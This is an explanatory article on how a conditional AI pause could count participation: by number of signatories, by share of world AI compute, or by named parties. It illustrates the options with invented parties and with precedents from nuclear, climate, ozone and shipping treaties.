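# Compute share or number of signatories: how to count participation in a conditional AI pause

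## What is a participation threshold, and why would an AI pause need one?

A participation threshold is the clause in an agreement that sets how much support the agreement needs before it binds anyone. Many treaties enter into force only when enough states have signed and ratified them. Similarly, members of a conditional AI pause would commit to stop or limit the development of the most capable AI systems, but the commitment would bind them only once enough others had joined.

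The participation threshold for a pause can be a number of signatories, such as three of the five leading developers, or a share of some total, such as half of the world's AI computing capacity. Where a few parties hold most of the capacity, the same group of signatories can meet one threshold and miss the other. The choice of threshold therefore affects whether a pause starts and how much AI development continues outside it.

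### The cost of pausing alone

Developers attach conditions to a pause because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and described the competitive disadvantage as real (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

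Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), took the gap as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep pace. That is plausible, though Amodei presents the 14 days as a starting point that may increase. Companies also have an interest in saying that caution hurts them, and none of these remarks includes an estimate of lost revenue or of how far a company fell behind its competitors.

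States face the same problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, reports that a common objection to its plan is that countries do not want to lose their lead to less cautious rivals. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by roughly as much as their lead over Chinese projects and no more, in a passage that Berkowitz quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

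The natural offer is therefore to pause only if others do. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined. He answered "I think so," Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The threshold in that question is 100 per cent, whether participation is counted by compute share or by number of signatories.

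### The assurance contract

Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a pledge that binds only when support reaches a stated level. Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes, and each is asked to sign a pledge that reads "I will pay £300 towards resurfacing if at least eight of us sign." Nobody owes anything until the eighth household signs, at which point each of the eight owes £300.

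The economist Alexander Tabarrok illustrates the logic with a flood in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). A river is rising, and only a dike six feet high will hold it. Each resident can help build the dike or stay at home. The figures below are the payoffs to one resident.

| | Helps, others do not | Stays home, others do not help | Helps, others help | Stays home, others help |
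|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people gather | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a contract, residents have two reasons to stay home. A resident who expects the others to stay home would lose 100 by working on a dike that will not hold, which Tabarrok describes as a lack of assurance. A resident who expects the others to turn up can free ride, getting 950 by staying home instead of 900 by helping.

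The mayor then announces that work will start only if enough people gather to finish the dike. Someone who turns up when too few others do now gets 0 instead of −100, which solves the assurance problem. People still have a reason to free ride, because staying at home while others build gets them 950 and helping gets them 900. The mayor could remove that reason too by announcing that the town will build if and only if everyone agrees, since anyone who stays at home would then prevent the dike from being built. But under that rule, a single refusal or mistake would be enough to leave the town to flood.

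Even the strict version can fail if residents expect others to refuse. If walking to the town hall takes a little effort, a resident who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to go, and neither does anyone who expects that resident to stay away. Tabarrok's remedy is a "dominant" assurance contract, in which the organiser pays every signer if too few people sign. When the contract requires everyone, and its price is lower than what the dike is worth to each resident, signing is each resident's best choice whatever the others do. It is hard to see who would fund such a payment for an AI pause, since it would have to be large enough to sway some of the richest companies and states in the world.

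The rest of the comparison carries over fairly well. For a developer, pausing alone corresponds to the −100 payoff, and racing on while rivals pause corresponds to the 950. A participation threshold lets a cautious developer commit to a pause without first taking the −100 loss, but by itself it does not stop anyone from preferring to stay out.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* includes a draft pledge of this kind for individual researchers. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each of the frontier laboratories sign. The paper does not specify K or N.

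A resident who stays at home does not lower the dike, but a developer that stays out of a pause can keep building the systems that the others have stopped building, and can take their lead. Signatories therefore need to know how much capacity remains outside the pause. Tabarrok's mayor counts workers only as a stand-in for feet of dike, which is fine if the workers are about equally strong, but AI developers have unequal capacity.

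### Four rules and five parties

There are four main ways to write the threshold.

- A **headcount rule** requires a number of signatories, each counting as one.
- A **share rule** requires that the signatories together hold a given percentage of some total, such as the world's AI compute or its supply of AI chips.
- A **double threshold** requires both a number and a share.
- A **named-party rule** lists particular parties, all of whom must join.

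The following example uses five invented parties to compare ways of counting participation on the same numbers. Party A holds 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, B 15 per cent, C 6 per cent, D 5 per cent and E 4 per cent. None of them represents a real company or state.

If the threshold is three of five parties, C, D and E can meet it with 15 per cent of compute, leaving the other 85 per cent outside the pause. A can meet a threshold of half of all compute alone, and the other four parties would not have to pause.

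| Rule, as applied to the five parties | C, D and E join (15%) | A joins alone (70%) | A, D and E join (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount: at least three of five | Met | Not met | Met |
| Share: at least half of compute | Not met | Met | Met |
| Double: three of five and half of compute | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Named parties: A and B | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A threshold of three out of five parties can produce a pause that covers most of the world's compute or only a small part of it, depending on whether A joins. Of the ten possible groups of three, the six that include A hold between 79 and 91 per cent of compute, and the four that leave A out hold between 15 and 26 per cent.

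A party is pivotal if its decision to join or refuse determines whether the threshold is met. If A, D and E are the only signatories under "three of five", each of them is pivotal, because the pause lapses if any one withdraws. Tabarrok gives this position some importance because a person who knows that the project fails without them cannot free ride. Which parties are pivotal, and what they can demand for signing, depends heavily on the rule.

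### What the rules count

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips of many makes and generations, so analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two.

A share also needs a denominator, the total it is divided by. Dividing by "all AI chips in the world" would give C a different percentage from dividing by "all AI chips in the hands of frontier developers". The share needs a base date too, the day whose figures everyone uses, because chip holdings change every month. If the world total on the base date were ten million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), C's 6 per cent would be 600,000. Outside compute is whatever the non-signatories hold.

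A rule that counts signatories doesn't require an estimate of total compute, but it must define who counts as a party. The usual candidates are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability. It is unclear exactly who belongs in that group, and open-weight developers make it harder to define. They publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can run and modify the models on their own machines. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap. An open-weight developer may own little compute and still matter a good deal to whether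 a pause works.

### The threshold is not the limit

People also use "threshold" for what a pause forbids, which is easy to confuse with the participation threshold when both involve compute. Suppose an agreement says that once parties holding 60 per cent of the world's AI compute have joined, no party will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The participation threshold is the 60 per cent, a share of the world's stock of AI chips, and it determines whether the pause binds anyone. The limit on what members may do is 10^26 operations in a single training run.

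An agreement could meet a demanding threshold for compute share and still leave out a party able to exceed the limit many times over. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets about 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes some 29,000 H100s a hundred days. Those chips are about 0.3 per cent of the illustrative world total of ten million. E, the smallest of the five parties, would hold 400,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in about a week if it could put all of them on one job.

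Some proposals contain a third kind of condition, which concerns danger rather than membership. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, has proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which AI development would pause when government AI safety institutes find its risks unacceptable. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer pauses certain work when its model fails a set of safety tests, and other developers pause related work after they learn of the failure. Both are conditional pauses, but the condition is a finding about a model or about AI in general. A pause could need both a participation threshold and a safety finding. The threshold would determine when the agreement starts to bind, and the finding would determine when its members must stop.

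### Why the question arose in 2026

For years, the people calling for a slowdown were mostly outside the leading companies. But on 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to explicitly call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios.

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that later had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that they were requesting the ability to slow down, not a pause.

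*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, made a longer argument and set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and on its own. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step by itself. Berkowitz recorded that Elon Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay's direction within the day.

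David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their talk of slowing down was an attempt to capture the regulators. His objection has some merit, because a developer that sets a condition it never expects others to meet gives up nothing by signing. But that developer would be bound if the others did sign, so the level of the threshold is a fair test of how serious the offer is.

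It is possible to support slowing AI development while opposing a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still proposed legislation to slow it down. Any agreement that slows development without halting it faces the same question about who has to join.

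On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also call these limits thresholds. As Constantin noted, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

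## How do existing AI agreements and proposals count who has joined?

Five agreements and proposals count states or employees, or give particular countries a special position: a draft treaty on a compute cap, the Council of Europe's AI convention, two draft proposals to halt superintelligence, and a pledge for researchers. None of their participation clauses refers to a share of the world's compute or chip supply, and some of the texts leave open when they would become binding.

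A treaty's entry-into-force clause usually sets the participation threshold. A state first signs to signal that it intends to join, and later ratifies to give its formal consent. It then deposits a document recording the ratification with an official called the depositary, who keeps the count. Once the count reaches the number in the clause, the treaty enters into force, often after a short delay, but only for the states that have ratified.

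### Any two states

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty, open to all states, that would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it. Members would then prohibit AI systems that take more than 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the earlier example. For states that ratify later, the treaty would take effect 30 days after they ratify.

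Under this clause, any two states can start the moratorium. If the five parties were states, D and E could start it with 9 per cent of compute between them, while A, B and C could keep training larger models. A and B could also start it, with 85 per cent, without waiting for the three smaller parties to decide.

This does little to reassure a government that will pause only if its main rival does. If the United States ratified first, hoping that China would follow, and Iceland ratified next, the moratorium would bind the United States 60 days later even though China had not joined. To withdraw, the United States would have to give six months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests at risk. It would probably avoid this situation by waiting to deposit its ratification until China was ready to do so on the same day. The pause would then depend mainly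 on a private arrangement between the two governments, and the number of ratifications required by the treaty would add very little.

There is a decent case for requiring only a few states to join when an agreement's early work is mostly talking. Two states could usefully begin the hotline, annual Geneva conferences and negotiations towards an international agency that Miotti's draft provides for, but the draft's moratorium starts on the same day as the hotline.

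### Five ratifications, three from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, uses a slightly more demanding count for its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it (World Economic Forum, 2024). Countries outside Europe can also join.

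Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino are all members and were among the first to sign. Their ratifications alone would satisfy the clause, though none of them has a frontier developer.

That is not much of a flaw for this convention. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), it includes risk management, documentation, transparency and oversight. A state can usefully do these things whatever other states do, and it loses little if they don't follow. A state that stops frontier development may lose a lot if others don't, so the number five, which was set for an easier problem, may not suit a pause.

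The requirement that three of the five come from a particular group is more useful. A pause agreement could similarly require, for example, five ratifications, including two from states that host a frontier developer. This would still be a headcount, but five states without frontier developers could no longer meet it.

### The United States and China first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the two states the team thinks matter most. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and take in as many other countries as possible over time.

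They base this on how soon other developers would catch up. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but if they are close, China's participation would add more time than the American pause provides by itself, and a rule that gives every signature the same weight cannot reflect that.

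The draft agreement doesn't make this a condition for entry into force. It schedules a review conference for three years after entry into force, but its articles on the coalition, amendments and withdrawal don't set a required number of ratifications. In practice, the agreement could hardly operate without both the United States and China. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body below it. Any permitted training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

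So this is effectively a named-party rule. If A and B were the named parties in the five-party example, the coalition would start with 85 per cent of compute, and either could block it by staying out.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, shares much of the wording but spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, each with one vote, and five are for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most questions are decided by majority, so the United States and China could lose a vote even when they agreed. Under Scher and colleagues' version, either country can block any council decision.

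The web draft has no entry-into-force clause either. Members would have to register their large chip clusters within 120 days of a date that cannot be determined from the draft. According to the website, its writers are not well versed in international law, so the omission may be an oversight. It is fairly serious because both texts would deny AI chips to non-members and allow "protective actions" against any state, member or not, that tried to build superintelligence. These actions would usually begin with measures such as sanctions and could go as far as sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

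Penalties of this kind, if they are large enough, deal with the free riding that an ordinary threshold still allows, because they remove the advantage of staying out. But the penalty has to be credible, and D and E, with 9 per cent of compute between them, could not do much to stop A. An agreement that relies on pressure therefore especially needs strong members on its first day. A blank threshold does not guarantee them, and the negotiators would probably have to settle the matter.

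Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both powers would attract nearly all other states. This is plausible given the two powers' influence, but the forecast hasn't been directly tested. They also point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties, so an agreement can have a very large membership and still lack the few states that matter most.

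They also sketch a slower route, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development, then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits would come later, once each government had some evidence of how the other behaves, which a count of ratifications could not provide.

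### NATO and China

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that a wider group signs, consisting of China and the members of NATO. The paper is about how an agreement should end, so it offers no clause to bring this membership about. Finke expects signatories to put pressure on all other states, and thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would join. Finke also plans for a worse case, in which some states with much less capability stay out.

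Those holdouts affect how easily members should be able to leave. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would need time to withdraw and stay ahead before that country finishes building. The quickest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

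This gives drafters a reason to settle the threshold and the exit clause together. If a pause starts with only C, D and E, 85 per cent of compute is outside it, and its members would want a quick way out. A pause that waits for nearly every capable state could hold its members for longer. Miotti's draft sets a threshold of two states and requires six months' notice to leave, which would make a cautious state uneasy. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state would find that hard to accept without knowing who else would join.

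Finke also notices that a named party can gain power over when an agreement ends. Some proposals would lift the restrictions once the world has set up a joint AI project. If the text required a particular state to join that project, the state could keep the restrictions in place for everyone by refusing.

### Developers and their staff

There are far fewer frontier developers than states, so a few signatures can cover most frontier development, and a single refusal can leave a large share of it uncovered.

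The coordinated pausing scheme, which is triggered when a model fails a safety test, sets no minimum number of developers. Which developers are expected to pause depends on which of its four versions is used. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause together. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any client's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires all developers to test their models and pause after a failure.

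The signed version has no participation threshold, so it can take effect even if A and B don't sign. Suppose only C, D and E sign. If E's model fails, C and D must pause related work while A and B carry on. If A's model fails instead, A has promised nothing, and its rivals may never hear about the failure. The legal version avoids this within one country because A would have to comply even if it hadn't agreed to.

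The May 2026 pledge for individual researchers counts signers separately at each laboratory and binds them only once every laboratory has at least N. Suppose N is 100, and 400 people sign at laboratory A, 250 at B, 150 at C, 120 at D and 99 at E. None of these 1,019 people would be bound until one more person signed at E, and then all 1,020 would be.

Requiring at least N signers at each laboratory protects a researcher at A from stopping work while the staff of E continue. It also lets a single laboratory block the pledge if too few of its staff are worried enough to sign, or if its management talks them out of it. A laboratory with fewer than N employees would block the pledge even if all of them signed. A single total across the industry, like the one for *Pacing the Frontier*, would prevent this, but then all the signers could come from A and B.

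A laboratory that lost 400 researchers for a few months would also still have its compute, and it could move the remaining staff to its most important projects. The number of signers is decent evidence of how people in the industry feel, but much weaker evidence of how far development would slow down.

Amodei's two essays describe the members by type. The September essay starts with companies in democratic countries and adds authoritarian governments later, whereas MIRI's proposal includes China from the start. The democratic companies would slow down while Chinese developers were still free to continue, which would be workable only while those companies kept their lead. The legislation he proposed in November would not need signatures. Companies could lobby against it, but once in force it would apply to them whether or not they agreed.

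### Where compute comes in

These proposals often use compute to limit training, not to count participants. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate models above a set amount of training compute. The thresholds range from 10^21 operations in Miotti's draft, which sets its moratorium threshold much higher, to 10^25 in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Compute is appealing partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so regulators can count them.

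A share rule could use the same property, but it would require figures on states' large concentrations of chips before the treaty has any members. Under Miotti's draft, states report those concentrations as a duty of membership.

Relying on compute share is also open to an objection in principle. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must track down old chips as well as new ones because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their proportion of the total. With the illustrative world total of ten million H100-equivalents, a treaty that waited for 99 per cent of compute to join would leave 100,000 H100-equivalents outside. A party that held them all and ran them at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents,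 would need about five years.

With a limit that low, outsiders could break it even if members held a very high share of compute. A share rule makes more sense for an agreement with a higher limit. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the same 100,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly ten months to reach it, giving members some time to notice and respond.

Counting states could leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but would have difficulty signing in the ordinary way because of its diplomatic position. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection, much as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This declaration would not add to a count of ratifications, but it could be enough to start the pause under a threshold based on chip supply, if the rule accepted declarations.

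## What happened when other treaties counted states, shares or both?

Governments have tried all four ways of writing a participation threshold, in agreements on weapons, pollution, shipping and trade. Of the eight agreements below, the quickest took effect in under four months, and one has not taken effect after 30 years. Their members took on very different obligations, so the threshold explains only part of the difference in timing.

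### Fifty states without nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bars its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its entry into force depended only on how many states ratified it. Article 15, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), required 50 ratifications and then a 90-day wait. A UN conference adopted the treaty in July 2017. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

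Those 50 states include Nauru, Niue, Tuvalu and the Holy See, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. As expected, none of the 50 had nuclear weapons, because every nuclear-armed state had boycotted the negotiations, as had most of NATO, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported, and the world still had more than 12,000 warheads. All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty, along with the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

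A threshold of 50 states made sense for the treaty's supporters, who wanted to build a norm against nuclear weapons even without the nuclear powers' approval. As with the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state with little to give up can join regardless of what others do.

The same clause would be a poor model for starting a pause. The parties with the least to give up tend to join first, and a headcount rule lets them start the agreement by themselves. None of the first 50 members of the nuclear ban had warheads when they joined. South Africa, the closest to an exception, had dismantled its weapons programme long before. By comparison, C, D and E would bring 15 per cent of compute with them if they met a threshold of three out of five.

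### Forty-four named states

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had gone to the opposite extreme in 1996. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it (Article XIV, in Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2019).

According to the annex, the negotiators started with the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, that had taken part in its 1996 session. They then listed those that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. A reactor was a rough sign that a country might one day be able to build a bomb. The resulting 44 states included all those with nuclear weapons, as well as Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, and each received the same veto.

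Thirty-five of them have ratified, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The other nine are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Many other states have ratified the treaty, and Tonga became the 179th overall in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

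The treaty has also moved further from taking effect. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. The US Senate voted on the treaty in 1999, but it fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and no president has brought it back for a vote.

India told the other negotiators that the entry-into-force clause had no precedent and was contrary to customary international law. It also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. India's refusal blocked adoption in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, but Australia took an identical draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Under the clause, the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

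Article XIV offers only a weak remedy for delay. If the treaty has not taken effect after three years, the states that have ratified can hold a conference on how to speed things up. UNODA lists 13 of these conferences between 1999 and 2023. The conferences cannot remove a state from the annex, and individual states cannot waive the condition for themselves. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, did allow such waivers. The annex also isn't updated as countries change, so the United Arab Emirates, which has since built power reactors, is not on it.

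The test ban has still had some effect. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests after 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. It is hard to know how much of this decline is due to the treaty, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992.

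An easier threshold would have had benefits too. If the negotiators had required ratification by any 60 states, the treaty would have taken effect long ago. Britain and France would be legally bound by it, and members would be able to demand on-site inspections, though the United States and China would still be outside the treaty.

A named-party rule ensures that an agreement never starts without the parties on its list, but it also lets the least willing of them delay the start. The nuclear powers could tolerate the wait because they lost fairly little by not testing in the meantime, whereas AI developers would lose more by waiting.

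### The same two numbers, in Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have nearly the same double threshold, 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions. But Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, while Paris took less than one.

Under Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, the treaty could take effect only after at least 55 parties had joined. These had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries had no emissions targets, and their emissions did not count towards the share. China's approval in August 2002 therefore raised the number of parties by one but left the share unchanged.

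The published text of the *Kyoto Protocol* came with a table of 1990 emissions for this purpose. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the total and Russia had 17.4 per cent. The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Without the United States, the other countries could reach at most 63.9 per cent. Without Russia as well, they could reach only 46.5 per cent.

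Japan, the next largest with 8.5 per cent, was in a weaker position because the others could still have reached 55.4 per cent without it if they all joined. Australia announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify, which made Japan's participation necessary, but Japan had accepted the protocol the day before.

Iceland became the fifty-fifth party on 23 May 2002, which gave the protocol the number of parties it needed. Reaching the required share took another two and a half years, because it depended on Russia, which was slow to ratify. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

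The base date also helped Russia. Its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, but the table used its 1990 figure, so Russia was pivotal partly because of emissions from factories that had since closed.

Kyoto showed that when the largest party refuses to join, a share rule can give its bargaining power to the next largest. The rule also did not keep the largest party, the United States, in the agreement. Under a 55 per cent threshold, only a party with more than 45 per cent can block the agreement alone, and the United States had 36 per cent. A, with 70 per cent of compute, would have a veto under the same threshold.

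When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they kept the two numbers but measured the share against global greenhouse gas emissions. Fifteen parties ratified it on 22 April 2016, the first day they could, and 13 of them were small island states or other small countries in the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. They counted toward the required number of parties but added almost nothing to the share of emissions.

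The shares were public, so anyone could work out which countries were still needed. The World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, did this within days in *Getting Over the Finish Line*. It calculated that countries that had joined or promised to join early, including the United States and China, accounted for 49.3 per cent. Russia alone could have closed the gap. So could any two of Brazil, India and Japan, or Japan, South Korea and South Africa together.

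The United States and China ratified the Paris Agreement together on 3 September, as two rivals might ratify an AI pause, and added 38 per cent of global emissions to the total. On 21 September the number of ratifying states reached 60, but they accounted for only 47.5 per cent of emissions, according to *Paris Agreement Ratification Update* (Cage, 2016). India added about 4 points on 2 October, and the European Union took the total past the emissions threshold on 5 October. The agreement came into force on 4 November.

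Russia had said that it would not rush to catch up with the others, but this time its delay did not matter. It accounted for about 8 per cent of emissions, and because no larger emitter had refused to join, several combinations of other countries could meet the threshold without it.

The clause explains only part of this speed. Kyoto set binding targets for industrialised countries, whereas Paris requires each country to prepare a pledge but lets it choose what to promise. Governments also had a reason to hurry before the US election on 8 November 2016, because Donald Trump had promised to leave the agreement. A pause would demand something closer to what Kyoto did, so Kyoto's seven years are probably a better guide than Paris's eleven months.

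### China at 20 per cent or 27

The Paris shares came from a fixed table of the latest emissions each country had reported to the UN by the time of the agreement. *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'* (Yeo, 2016) compared this table with newer estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research group.

| | Share in the Paris table | Global Carbon Project, for 2014 |
|---|---|---|
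| China | 20% | 27% |
| United States | 18% | 15% |
| Both together | 38% | 42% |

China's figure in the table was from 2005, before a decade of rapid growth, while the American figure was much more recent. Comparing the Paris table with the Global Carbon Project's estimates exaggerates the error somewhat, because the table covers all greenhouse gases and the estimates cover only carbon dioxide, of which China emits a larger share.

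The old figures made very little difference. If the two countries had counted for 42 per cent and everyone else's share had stayed the same, the agreement would have crossed the threshold three days sooner, with India's ratification. The old figures would have mattered much more if China had refused to join, because a table that understated its emissions by several points would also have understated the share of emissions outside the agreement.

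The fixed table gave negotiators a stable target. Nobody could dispute the total halfway through or find that a ratification counted for less than expected. Governments can accept out-of-date shares if they know the figures and expect the agreement to pass the threshold comfortably. This would be riskier for compute, where a table could be badly out of date within a year.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Developers or states that want a pause to lapse when A leaves would have to write that into the agreement, because the participation threshold would otherwise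 protect them only when the pause starts.

### Two-thirds of consumption by a fixed date

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. Under Article 16, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. If they had missed that date, the protocol would have taken effect 90 days after they met the conditions.

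They met it. By the start date, the members included the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Economic Community, and represented about four-fifths of consumption. A few industrial economies used most of these chemicals, so the required share was the main constraint. The requirement for eleven ratifications mainly prevented two or three of them from starting alone.

The base year was already over when negotiators settled the text, so a government could not increase its weight by buying more of the chemicals before the deadline. A pause that measured compute on a future date would give the parties a reason to buy chips before then, to gain influence and to start the pause with a larger stock.

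A past base year works less well for parties whose consumption is growing. China and India consumed fairly little in 1986, so the threshold could be met without them, but their use was rising. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive.

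Both measures probably mattered at least as much as the threshold. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes for most uses, so a member gave up a particular product, not refrigeration as a whole. Developers that paused frontier AI would have no such substitute to sell.

### Ships, flags and tonnage

Shipping treaties usually count both the number of states that join and their share of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage, a standard measure of a ship's internal volume. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, keeps the count.

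The IMO's members adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in February 2004. Ships take in water for stability and release it elsewhere, often with foreign species in it. The convention requires them to treat or manage this water. It would enter into force twelve months after 30 states with at least 35 per cent of world shipping tonnage had joined. By early 2012 more than 30 states had joined, but they had only about 26 per cent of the tonnage.

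In November 2015 several new ratifications, including Indonesia's, brought the total so close to 35 per cent of tonnage that the IMO could not immediately tell whether the convention had met the threshold. The fleet changes constantly as owners buy, scrap and re-register ships, so the IMO had to recalculate the figures, and the new total fell just short. The convention met the threshold when Finland joined on 8 September 2016, bringing the total to 52 states with 35.14 per cent of tonnage, and it came into force a year later.

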